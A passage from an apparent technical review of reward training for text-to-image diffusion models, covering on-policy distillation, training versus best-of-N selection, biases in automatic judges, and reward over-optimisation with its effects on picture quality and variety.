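where ε is the largest error in the predicted direction, L_r is how sharply the reward can change with the picture, and L_v is how sharply the correct direction can change with the half-finished picture. If L_r = 10 and L_v = 2, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 takes an error below about 0.003. This is a worst case, and real students may do better. But as the error shrinks, the random part of the training gradient stays the same size, so the last improvements are the hardest to learn.

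On-policy distillation, which Xu and colleagues used to merge Qwen's generation and editing models, addresses the mismatch between training and use. The student learns to match the teacher's prediction at the half-finished pictures z_k that it reaches by its own steps:

loss = average of ‖v_θ(z_k, t_k, c) − v_teacher(z_k, t_k, c)‖².

The teacher gives a full direction at each of these points, whereas a scorer gives one number per picture. DMD also has the advantage of learning from the student's own output, but it compares distributions, while this loss compares individual predictions.

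### Merging several specialists into one student

Most 2026 work on this method uses it to combine abilities. *DiffusionOPD* (2026) trains a separate teacher for each reward and distils them all into one student with the same number of steps.

In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Swift-Image, a six-billion-parameter generator. They used DiffusionNFT to train specialists in parallel, merged them, and then used distribution matching to reduce the number of steps. They preferred this to one large reward-training run on several tasks, where progress on one task tended to undo progress on another and runs long enough for the slowest task became unstable. The faster, distilled version scored higher overall on editing than the slower one, so distilling after reward training need not reduce quality, at least for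 editing.

A specialist with a high score is not always a good teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation in Diffusion Models* (Chow, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the method on 13 tasks in generating, editing and combining pictures. Reward training on a single task raised teachers' scores on that task by up to 28.2%, but students that learned from such teachers did up to 42.5% worse on editing tests outside their training. Training one model on all the rewards together preserved a broader range of abilities, but it needs the scorers running throughout, whereas distillation needs only the finished teachers.

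The best version also depended on whether Chow and colleagues gave every method the same training time or the same number of examples. DanceOPD, which queries the teacher at a few points on each path, usually won when training time was equal. When the number of examples was equal, the usual winner was DiffusionOPD, which queries the teacher at many points, and the number of queries per path accounted for 83% of its lead.

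*On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses no separate teachers. It uses the scorers' gradients to make two slightly shifted versions of the student's own predictions, one towards higher scores and one towards lower scores, then trains the student towards the first and away from the second. This keeps the decoder and scorer out of the student's gradient calculation, which saves memory.

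*Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) merges specialist generators and reduces the number of steps in the same training run. It uses four versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on CLIP, GenEval, lettering and PickScore, to teach a single four-step student, choosing the teacher by the type of prompt. The student outperformed the original generator with 28 steps on all six reported measures, including HPSv2 and ImageReward, which none of the teachers had been trained on. On lettering, it also beat the four-step students taught by a single specialist, but several of those remained better at their own speciality.

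## Does training achieve more than selection?

Training with Flow-GRPO and selection from 2,048 pictures with SANA 1.5 both reached GenEval scores of about 0.95. Since the scores are so similar, training may only make the base model's good pictures more frequent. In that case, a developer with enough samples and a good way to choose among them could skip training. But training may instead yield pictures that the base model almost never produces, and then no practical number of samples could replace it.

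Training and selection differ in degree. If the base model gets a prompt right with probability q, at least one of N pictures is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Suppose training raises the success rate to 90%. To match that, the base model needs seven pictures if q = 0.3, 45 if q = 0.05, and about 2,300 if q = 0.001.

Researchers disagree about whether training achieves more than selection for language models, where the base model often catches up with the trained model when both get many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the answer depends on the training pipeline. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, it improved the success rate both with one attempt and with 32.

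### How many base pictures one trained picture is worth

Bhatnagar defined the exchange rate between selection and training as the smallest N at which best-of-N from the base model is right as often as one picture from the trained generator. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained generator was its public Flow-GRPO version, trained on GenEval's reward. The 398 test prompts were new but followed GenEval's wording. Of these, 258 asked for harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector can recognise, such as three books and four bottles. The other 140 used everyday objects that the detector cannot recognise.

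The picker was InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model that answered a single question about whether the picture showed the prompt. It was separate from both judges. One judge was a different vision-language model, which answered separate questions about objects, numbers, colours and positions. The other applied GenEval's rules to boxes from a detector not used in training. A picture counted as correct only if both judges passed it. Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the budget of 16 pictures and the main test in a written plan before generating any test pictures.

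| Method | Prompts with a correct picture |
|---|---|
| Base model, one picture | 41.2% |
| Base model, best-of-16 with PickScore | 46.5% |
| Base model, best-of-16 with CLIP | 47.2% |
| Base model, best-of-16 with the vision-language picker | 58.8% |
| Base model, best-of-16 with a perfect picker | 75.6% |
| Trained generator, one picture | 68.0% |
| Trained generator, best-of-16 with the vision-language picker | 77.8% |

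The perfect picker has access to the judges' verdicts, so it finds a correct picture whenever the judges would pass one. With this picker, the base model needs N = 7.5 pictures (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0) to match one picture from the trained generator. With the practical picker, best-of-16 is 9.3 points behind the trained generator's single picture, and drawing 32 pictures raises its accuracy only to 60.3%. Most of the shortfall occurs because the practical picker often passes over a correct picture. A developer can also use both methods together, since the same picker adds almost ten points to the trained generator (last row).

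The main result depended on the judge. Best-of-16 trailed the trained generator by 9.6 points according to the detector alone but led by 2.0 according to the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore had people label pictures without knowing which generator had made them. They called 70.4% of the selected pictures and 75.9% of the trained generator's pictures correct, a gap of 5.5 points. The gap was 6.5 points in a second check, which was planned in advance and used a new random draw.

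In a third check, people judged the perfect picker's choices and searched for correct pictures themselves. The table shows how many percentage points people put the chosen base picture ahead of (+) or behind (−) one trained picture.

| Who chose the base picture | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B picker, from 16 (first check) | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
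| 8B picker, from 16 (second check) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38B picker, from 16 (second check) | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker, from 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker, from 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

When a prompt asks for a position, such as one object to the left of another, the trained generator does far better than selection, whichever scorer does the selecting. On the remaining prompts, selection does as well as training or better. The overall gap therefore depends on the share of position prompts in a test, which is 20% for Bhatnagar's prompts and 18% for GenEval's.

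For the last row, a labeller looked through up to eight base pictures for each prompt and stopped at the first correct one. On prompts without a position, three pictures were enough to match the trained generator (76.2% against 75.9%). On prompts with a position, the labeller found a correct picture among eight only 52% of the time, compared with 92% for one picture from the trained generator. This procedure may favour the base model, because the labeller has up to eight chances to pass a wrong picture by mistake, so the true gap on position prompts may be larger.

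Training also fails to help with some prompts that don't specify positions. When prompts specified the numbers of two kinds of object, people judged the selected pictures correct 18 percentage points more often than the trained generator's. This may be because each of Flow-GRPO's counting prompts in training specifies the number of only one kind of object.

Bhatnagar found a similar overall gap with FLUX.1-dev, where best-of-16 trailed by 8.1 points, though people did not check those pictures. Selection did better on lettering. When text-recognition software picked the pictures, the base model matched a generator trained on the same software's score at N = 5.6. Only a vision-language model judged that comparison, but it suggests that selection is a viable alternative to training when the reward is also good at picking pictures.

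### Why the judges err in opposite directions

Bhatnagar compared the judges with people on the pictures from the first human check.

| Judge | Correct pictures passed (selected / trained) | Wrong pictures passed (selected / trained) | Selected minus trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | −5.5 |
| Detector | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% | +0.5 |

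The detector misses twice as many of the correct pictures from selection as of those from training. Most of the difference comes from prompts with colours. The detector checks colours with the same classifier as GenEval's reward, so training on that reward may have taught the generator to draw colours that the classifier recognises easily. The shared classifier cannot explain the whole difference, because it remained when Bhatnagar substituted a classifier trained elsewhere. With the substitute, the difference was almost as large on the first check's pictures and about half as large on the second's.

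The vision-language judge passes correct pictures equally often from both sources, but it passes wrong pictures much more often when they come from selection, because it tends to miss the same mistakes as the picker. This is enough to hide the gap. People called 70.4% of the selected pictures correct. The judge passed 95.0% of those and 34.7% of the rest, or 77.1% of all selected pictures. The same calculation for the trained generator gives 76.6%.

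The second human check showed the same pattern, although the detector's error there could have been due to chance. Averaged over both checks, the detector overstated the gap by 4.5 points and the vision-language judge understated it by 8.0. Two other vision-language judges, one from another family and one four times as large, were also too lenient towards the selected pictures. Bhatnagar recommends that people check the selected pictures in any comparison of this kind.

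### Which skills training adds

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared the same two generators one skill at a time. They generated 32 pictures for each of GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which Flow-GRPO had trained on. A picture passed only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object, which is stricter than GenEval's usual rule.

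| Skill | One picture, base → trained | At least one of 32, base → trained | Base pictures needed to match one trained picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% → 95% | 99% → 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% → 94% | 99% → 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% → 89% | 96% → 97% | 5 |
| Colours of two objects | 37% → 79% | 90% → 98% | 8 |
| Position | 16% → 94% | 69% → 100% | more than 128 |

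Zhang and Liu call the change in the first four skills sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly every prompt within 32 tries. They call the change in position unlocking, because the base model never solved 31 of the 100 position prompts in 32 tries, and the trained generator solves those prompts 93% of the time. The change in colouring two objects is partly sharpening and partly unlocking.

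For most skills, a prompt's success rate after training depends on how often the base model solved it before. Among prompts for skills other than position, those that the base model never solved reached an average of 31%, and those it solved 9 to 16 times out of 32 reached 93%. Position was the exception, with averages of 93% and 95%. The base model had trouble placing the objects as well as drawing them. On the 31 position prompts it never solved, it put the objects in the right places 5% of the time when it drew both, while the trained generator did so 98% of the time.

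The exchange rate over all 553 prompts is 31, which is far from the rate for any single skill. It is also much higher than Bhatnagar's 7.5, probably because GenEval's prompts are easier. The trained generator gets 91% of them right, and the base model needs many tries to reach that figure.

Zhang and Liu explain how training can teach the base model to do something it hardly ever does. Flow-GRPO can only favour the better pictures within a group. If the base model places the objects correctly in 1% of its pictures, a group of 24 contains no correct example 79% of the time. But all prompts share the same network, so if the base model makes the same mistake on many prompts, such as ignoring the word "left", successes on some of them can correct it on the others. These successes had a strong influence because position prompts made up 41% of Flow-GRPO's training samples.

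They tested this by training their own adapters while excluding 20 of the 80 kinds of object. After 26,000 training pictures of position prompts, the gain was only as large as that from one or two extra draws. After 78,000, the trained generator began to solve prompts that the base model had never solved in 32 tries. Its success rate on these prompts was 45% when training had included both of the prompt's objects and 14% when it had included neither. Training on another 17,000 pictures improved neither rate. Training therefore made existing successes more frequent before it produced new ones, and the new ability did not transfer fully to unfamiliar objects. These were single runs on a small budget, so the timing may differ elsewhere.

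This study's main weakness is that the same detector supplied the training reward and scored all the results. Bhatnagar's human labels make the conclusion about positions much more reliable, because they show the same large advantage.

Bhatnagar also tested when during denoising the trained generator gains its advantage, using 33 prompts on which training helped a lot. When the trained generator took the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model finished the picture, 89% of the gain remained. In the opposite order, only 30% remained. The early steps determine the layout, so this is consistent with the large effect on positions.

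The reward-tilted distribution gives another way to check whether training only reweights the base model's pictures. If correct pictures score 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct picture by e^λ, the same factor for every prompt. Bhatnagar found an average factor of about six, enough to raise a success rate from 10% to 40%. But the factor varied between prompts far more than chance explains, and it was larger where the base model was weak. With a uniform factor, the trained generator's accuracy would be 61.5%. The observed accuracy was 68.0%, though a small part of the difference comes from the estimation method.

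Even so, there seem to be few prompts that the base model can never solve. With up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained generator solved 20 of Bhatnagar's prompts that the base model didn't, and the base model solved 3 that the trained generator didn't. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Eight of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

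### When both generators draw many pictures

A developer who has trained a generator can still use best-of-N. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) therefore compares trained and untrained generators using the same number of pictures from each. It tests four training methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: Flow-GRPO, GRPO-Guard, DiffusionNFT and AWM, which is related to DiffusionNFT. Training used GenEval's reward. Each generator then drew 128 pictures for each prompt in GenEval2, which has more complex combinations of objects. A vision-language model scored each picture from 0 to 1, and the best picture was the one with the highest score.

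All four trained generators scored higher than the base model when each produced one picture, but the base model overtook all four when each produced more. The table gives the average best scores for the base model, Flow-GRPO and QUPO, which is Wang and Ying's own training method.

| Pictures per prompt | Base model | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
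| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

To explain the reversal, Wang and Ying rank each generator's pictures for a prompt by score. Let ΔQ(u) be the trained generator's score minus the base model's at rank u, where u = 0.5 is the median picture and u near 1 is the best. The trained generator's lead with N pictures is then

A_N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u)·N·u^(N−1) du.

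At N = 1, pictures of every rank count equally, but at N = 128, half of the weight falls on the best 0.5%. Training had improved the typical pictures but made the very best ones slightly worse, so the trained generators' lead over the base model shrank as N grew and then became a deficit. They did worst, relative to the base model, on the most complex prompts. On prompts with nine or ten elements, training hardly changed the score at N = 1, and all four trained generators were behind the base model at N = 128.

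Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard also fell behind the base model when one vision-language model picked the pictures and another judged them, so the result did not depend on using the same model for both. In Bhatnagar's comparison, a lenient judge favoured selection because only the base model's pictures had gone through a picker. Here the pictures from both generators went through one, so that bias should matter less.

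Bhatnagar found no such reversal. With a perfect picker for both generators, the trained one's lead fell from 26.8 points with one picture to 11.8 with 32. On the hardest prompts, it still led by 14.1 points with 128. The results probably differ because of the prompts. Bhatnagar's follow GenEval's templates, which Flow-GRPO trained on, whereas GenEval2's are longer and more varied.

QUPO is designed to avoid the loss by training for best-of-k directly. A picture's advantage for a given k is the average best score of the groups of k that include it, minus the average for the groups that don't. The four clock pictures, with scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, have advantages of 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5 for k = 1. For k = 2, the advantages are 0.33, 0, −0.17 and −0.17, so only the best picture has a positive one. QUPO sums each picture's advantages over every k from 1 to 16, using a chosen weight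 for each k.

With one picture, QUPO scored almost as high as Flow-GRPO, and with 128 it scored slightly higher than the base model. Stopping Flow-GRPO early did not have the same effect, since an earlier version with the same GenEval score as QUPO fell below the base model with only four pictures. The reversal therefore comes from training for the average picture, and a developer who plans to combine training with selection can avoid most of it.

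### When training pays for itself

Training uses a fixed amount of compute, while best-of-N uses extra compute for every prompt. If training takes H GPU-hours and selection takes Δ more GPU-seconds per prompt than generating one picture with the trained model, training uses less compute in total after 3,600·H/Δ prompts.

Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds per picture on an A100 processor for both generators. Drawing and scoring 16 pictures took 28.7 seconds, so Δ is about 26.9 seconds. Training that takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 million seconds, therefore breaks even at about 134,000 prompts.

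The estimate depends heavily on how much compute training takes. According to the owner of Flow-GRPO's code repository, the GenEval run takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, which doubles the break-even point to 267,000 prompts. A newer method reaches the same GenEval score in about 90 GPU-hours on faster H100 processors. Even if each H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, the break-even point falls to about 36,000 prompts.

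The break-even point also depends on how many pictures selection needs. For prompts that don't specify positions, three pictures from the base model are enough if a person picks the best one. That adds only 3.5 seconds of computation per prompt, so 1,000 GPU-hours of training would save computation overall only after about a million prompts. For prompts that do specify positions, even best-of-16 gives much worse results than training, so the break-even point understates the value of training there.

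A service would normally choose training if it has many users and their prompts resemble the training prompts. Selection suits small services, and prompts that no training reward covers. It also preserves more variety. One measure estimates how many clearly different pictures a set contains, and it gives 4.3 for 32 pictures from the base model and 3.1 for 32 from the trained generator.

### Evidence for aesthetic and preference scorers

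GenEval's reward and text recognition check only whether a picture matches its prompt, not whether people like it. Bhatnagar also ran the LAION aesthetic predictor, and random base pictures, selected pictures and trained pictures all averaged about 5.4. PickScore also rated the selected and trained pictures equally. By these two scorers, neither method made the pictures worse, but neither was used to make them more attractive.

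The most direct evidence on taste comes from Wang and Ying, who tested generators trained on PickScore. They took prompts from PartiPrompts and used HPSv2 both to pick the pictures and to score them. The trained generators' lead stayed roughly the same as the number of pictures to pick from rose from one to 128, so the reversal seen on GenEval2 did not appear. This may be because a preference score has no point at which a picture is simply correct, so training can raise the scores of even the best pictures.

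That result shows that training does better on another scorer. People might not agree, because PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP and may share some errors.

*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports large gains for the same base model after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore. PickScore rose from 21.79 to 23.31 on held-out prompts. On DrawBench, scores that were not used in training also rose, the aesthetic score from 5.41 to 5.92 and ImageReward from 0.82 to 1.28. These results do not show how many pictures the base model would have to generate for the best one to score as high.

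People have compared generators trained on different preference scorers. In a test by *HPSv3++*, 12 annotators compared two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, one trained on HPSv3++ and the other on HPSv3. They preferred the HPSv3++ version in 77.5% of comparisons, so the choice of scorer can matter a great deal. None of these studies included a human comparison between a generator trained on a preference scorer and the base model's pictures that the same scorer rated highest.

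## What happens when a scorer is optimised too far

Selection and training both raise the score, and at first the pictures usually improve too. If the optimisation continues, the score can keep rising while the pictures stop improving or get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How soon the pictures get worse depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

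### Small independent errors

Suppose a picture's score is its true quality plus an error, r = q + e, where q and e are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². The score then has variance 2σ² and standard deviation 1.41σ. The largest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 selection raises the average score by 1.77 × 1.41σ, or about 2.5σ.

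True quality rises by only half as much, 1.25σ. A picture can score highly because it is good or because the error happens to favour it, and here the two contribute equally. In general, the expected quality of a picture with score r is

E[q | r] = r · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

Selecting with an error-free scorer would have raised quality by 1.77σ, so the errors removed about 30% of the possible gain. But they never turn the gain into a loss. Even best-of-512, which raises the score by 4.3σ, still raises quality by 2.15σ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this model to explain why quality rises less than the score predicts. They point out that it cannot explain a fall in quality, which requires a different kind of error.

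### Rare large errors and systematic ones

A scorer might be exactly right about 999 pictures in 1,000 and overrate the remaining one by 20σ, whatever its quality. Best-of-16 would rarely draw an overrated picture and would raise quality by about 1.7σ on average. With 150 draws, the average gain would be 2.3σ, close to its peak. With 2,000 draws, at least one overrated picture would appear 86% of the time, and the average gain would fall to 0.9σ.

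Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the extreme case in which a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if these errors are independent of quality, and very high quality is much rarer than very large errors, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to the base model's level. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, quality keeps rising as long as better outputs exist.

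A KL penalty does not prevent the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose the scorer overrates one in a million of the base model's pictures by more than 1,000 points. If training raises that rate to one in a thousand and changes nothing else, the average score rises by at least about one point. The trained generator's KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.006 nats, and its average quality has hardly changed.

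Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two scorers for language models. On text from an ordinary chat model, the larger scorer's scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. PickScore and HPSv2, like CLIP, measure the similarity between two vectors. This similarity has a maximum, so their errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Both scorers can still make rare mistakes that are large for their range, like the imaginary scorer above. The favourable result for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably false for real errors.

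When every output is either right or wrong, as on GenEval, the spread of the scores matters as much as their average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model the scores of right and wrong answers as two bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-N first improves and then deteriorates. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

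N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If right pictures score 1 on average with a spread of 0.5, and wrong ones score 0 on average with a spread of 0.9, N* is about 23. Reducing the spread for wrong pictures to 0.7 raises N* to about 270,000. A small change in the scorer can therefore determine whether the deterioration matters in practice. Yano and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data and on scores for language models, but not on images.

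Systematic errors depend on some property of the picture. Let s be a picture's colour saturation, and suppose people like s = 1 best, with quality q = 2s − s². If the training pictures all had s below 0.5, where more saturation was always better, the scorer could learn the rule r = 1.5s, which fits those pictures fairly well. Raising s from 1 to 2 then doubles the score from 1.5 to 3 but lowers quality from 1 to 0. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length in language models, where longer answers may be better throughout the training data but extra length eventually stops helping.

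### The laws fitted on language models

Measuring the decline takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a six-billion-parameter scorer, the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller scorers and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

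They measured distance from the base model as d = √KL. With the gold score set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they disappear. Both values depend on the method and the scorer.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β·log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β·e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to drawing about 150 answers.

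The toy model corresponds to the linear term in the best-of-N formula. The largest of N draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2·log N), and d grows roughly as √(log N), so if the scorer made only small independent errors, true quality would rise in a straight line with d. Such errors lower α, the slope of that line. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to scorers failing on outputs unlike their training data.

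The best-of-N formula was chosen using data for N up to 1,000, and its predictions held for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. As the scorers grew, β fell smoothly, so larger scorers withstood more optimisation. A larger language model gained less from the same scorer, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

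KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-N. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model for the same improvement, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the small scorer's score. When Gao and colleagues plotted these two scores against each other instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score.

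### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they could not find a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence, the average gain in quality is at most

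σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Each part of the minimum limits the gain for a different reason. The limit involving K arises because choosing the best of N answers takes about log N nats and gains about σ·√(2·log N). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so even a perfect learner can do no better than choose the best of the roughly 2pM compared answers that suit the prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a scorer that come within a constant factor of the limit.

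They therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger K only adds a risk of over-optimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 38%.

Their formula levels off at large K, whereas the formulas of Gao and colleagues turn downwards. These results are compatible because the new formula gives the maximum gain any method could achieve, while the older ones describe what happened to particular models as optimisation continued.

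Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the number of training comparisons, M, by training scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each scorer, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. With the smallest scorers, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to clearly favour either. With larger scorers and noise-free labels, the results favoured √(log M) more clearly. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse in all cases.

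No one appears to have published a law of either kind for image generators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, but again for language models. For trained image generators, DPOK and *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) both have to use an upper bound in place of the KL divergence, and a law fitted to that bound might partly reflect how loose it is. Best-of-N doesn't need such a bound, because N determines the KL divergence almost exactly when pictures rarely repeat. It should therefore be possible to fit a best-of-N law for images.

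### What each reward did to Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues give the most detailed diagnosis of over-optimisation in image generators. They trained Janus-Pro, an open generator that builds pictures from discrete tokens, on one reward at a time: HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector; or ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 updates, during which they tracked several other scores.

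| Training reward | What rose | What fell | How the pictures looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2 and aesthetic scores | Detector and ORM scores | Striking backgrounds and vivid, often oversaturated colours |
| Object detector | Detector score | HPSv2, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simple scenes centred on the named objects, with less variety |
| ORM | ORM score | HPSv2, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simple scenes centred on the named objects, with less variety |

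In the HPSv2 run, the scores began to collapse soon after update 1,200. Scores from PickScore and two other general scorers did not improve steadily under any reward. Training on HPSv2 and the detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

Malformed objects appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. The seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro behaved much like the one-billion-parameter version.

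Their results on a separate benchmark, WISE, are more favourable to the rewards. WISE's prompts require some knowledge. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty, which count for 70%, 20% and 10% of the overall grade.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
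|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Every reward improved the smaller model, even in realism. HPSv2 and the detector both lowered the larger model's realism, and HPSv2 also lowered its overall grade. A weak generator seems to have enough room for improvement that even a flawed scorer helps, while a stronger one already has qualities that such a scorer can damage. Over-optimisation therefore depends on the generator's starting point as well as on the scorer.

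### Can scorers recognise a malformed picture?

To find out why no reward prevented malformed objects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, but only one had visible artefacts. A scorer earned one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.5.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
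|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

With 202 pairs, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPSv2's accuracy can't be distinguished from guessing. The aesthetic predictor scored the flawed picture higher more often than not, so training on it might even encourage artefacts.

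The detector and ORM instead have low accuracy because they gave tied scores to more than 70% of pairs. A bent tennis racket is still recognisable as a racket, for example, so the detector gives it the full score. When their scores differed, they scored the clean picture higher about three times in four. Ties provide no training signal in GRPO, so these rewards mostly fail to discourage artefacts, rather than encouraging them.

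ImageReward did best of the five, possibly because its annotators rated fidelity as well as preference. Even so, it was wrong on almost a third of the pairs. Hong and colleagues built a separate scorer, ArtifactReward, which reached 0.80 on the same test.

### Loss of meaning and loss of variety

Kang and colleagues distinguish two ways an over-optimised generator can collapse. In semantic collapse, the pictures no longer show what the prompt asks for. In diversity collapse, the pictures become too similar, as when DRaFT produced nearly identical high-scoring animals.

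The usual test for semantic collapse is to train on one scorer and measure with others that use the prompt. The aesthetic predictor suits this test as a training target because it doesn't receive the prompt, so it cannot penalise a picture for showing the wrong animal. *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on it with 45 animal names as prompts and used HPSv2 and PickScore as the checks. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, over-optimised the aesthetic score. Such checks can fail if the two scorers share a weakness. For example, HPSv2.1 gave high scores to the grainy pictures from a student trained with ImageReward in consistency distillation.

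For diversity, researchers generate many pictures and average the distance between pairs. LPIPS measures the distance using the internal features of an image-recognition network. DreamSim uses features trained to reflect how similar two pictures look to people. Kang and colleagues report both measures for the experiment with limited access to the aesthetic predictor:

| Method | HPSv2 | LPIPS distance | DreamSim distance |
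|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

PPO's pictures matched their prompts almost as badly as SEIKO's, but they were much more varied. A generator can therefore get worse at matching prompts without losing as much variety, so studies need to measure both. The results also depend on how variety is measured. PPO's pictures were nearly as varied as SQDF's by LPIPS, but DreamSim shows a clearer gap.

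A third measure of variety, the Vendi score, estimates how many clearly different pictures a set contains. As Rawal and colleagues explain, it starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of pictures. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of this table, scaled to add up to one. The Vendi score is then

exp(−Σ_i λ_i·log λ_i).

The score equals 1 for identical pictures and n for n completely different ones. For two pictures with a similarity of 0.8, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 1.38.

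Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, tested DDPO on a generator of celebrity faces that takes no prompt. Training on the aesthetic score raised that score only from 5.11 to 5.55 on a ten-point scale. But the Vendi score, a measure of variety computed here from CLIP features of 2,142 pictures, fell by more than half, from 10.34 to 4.55.

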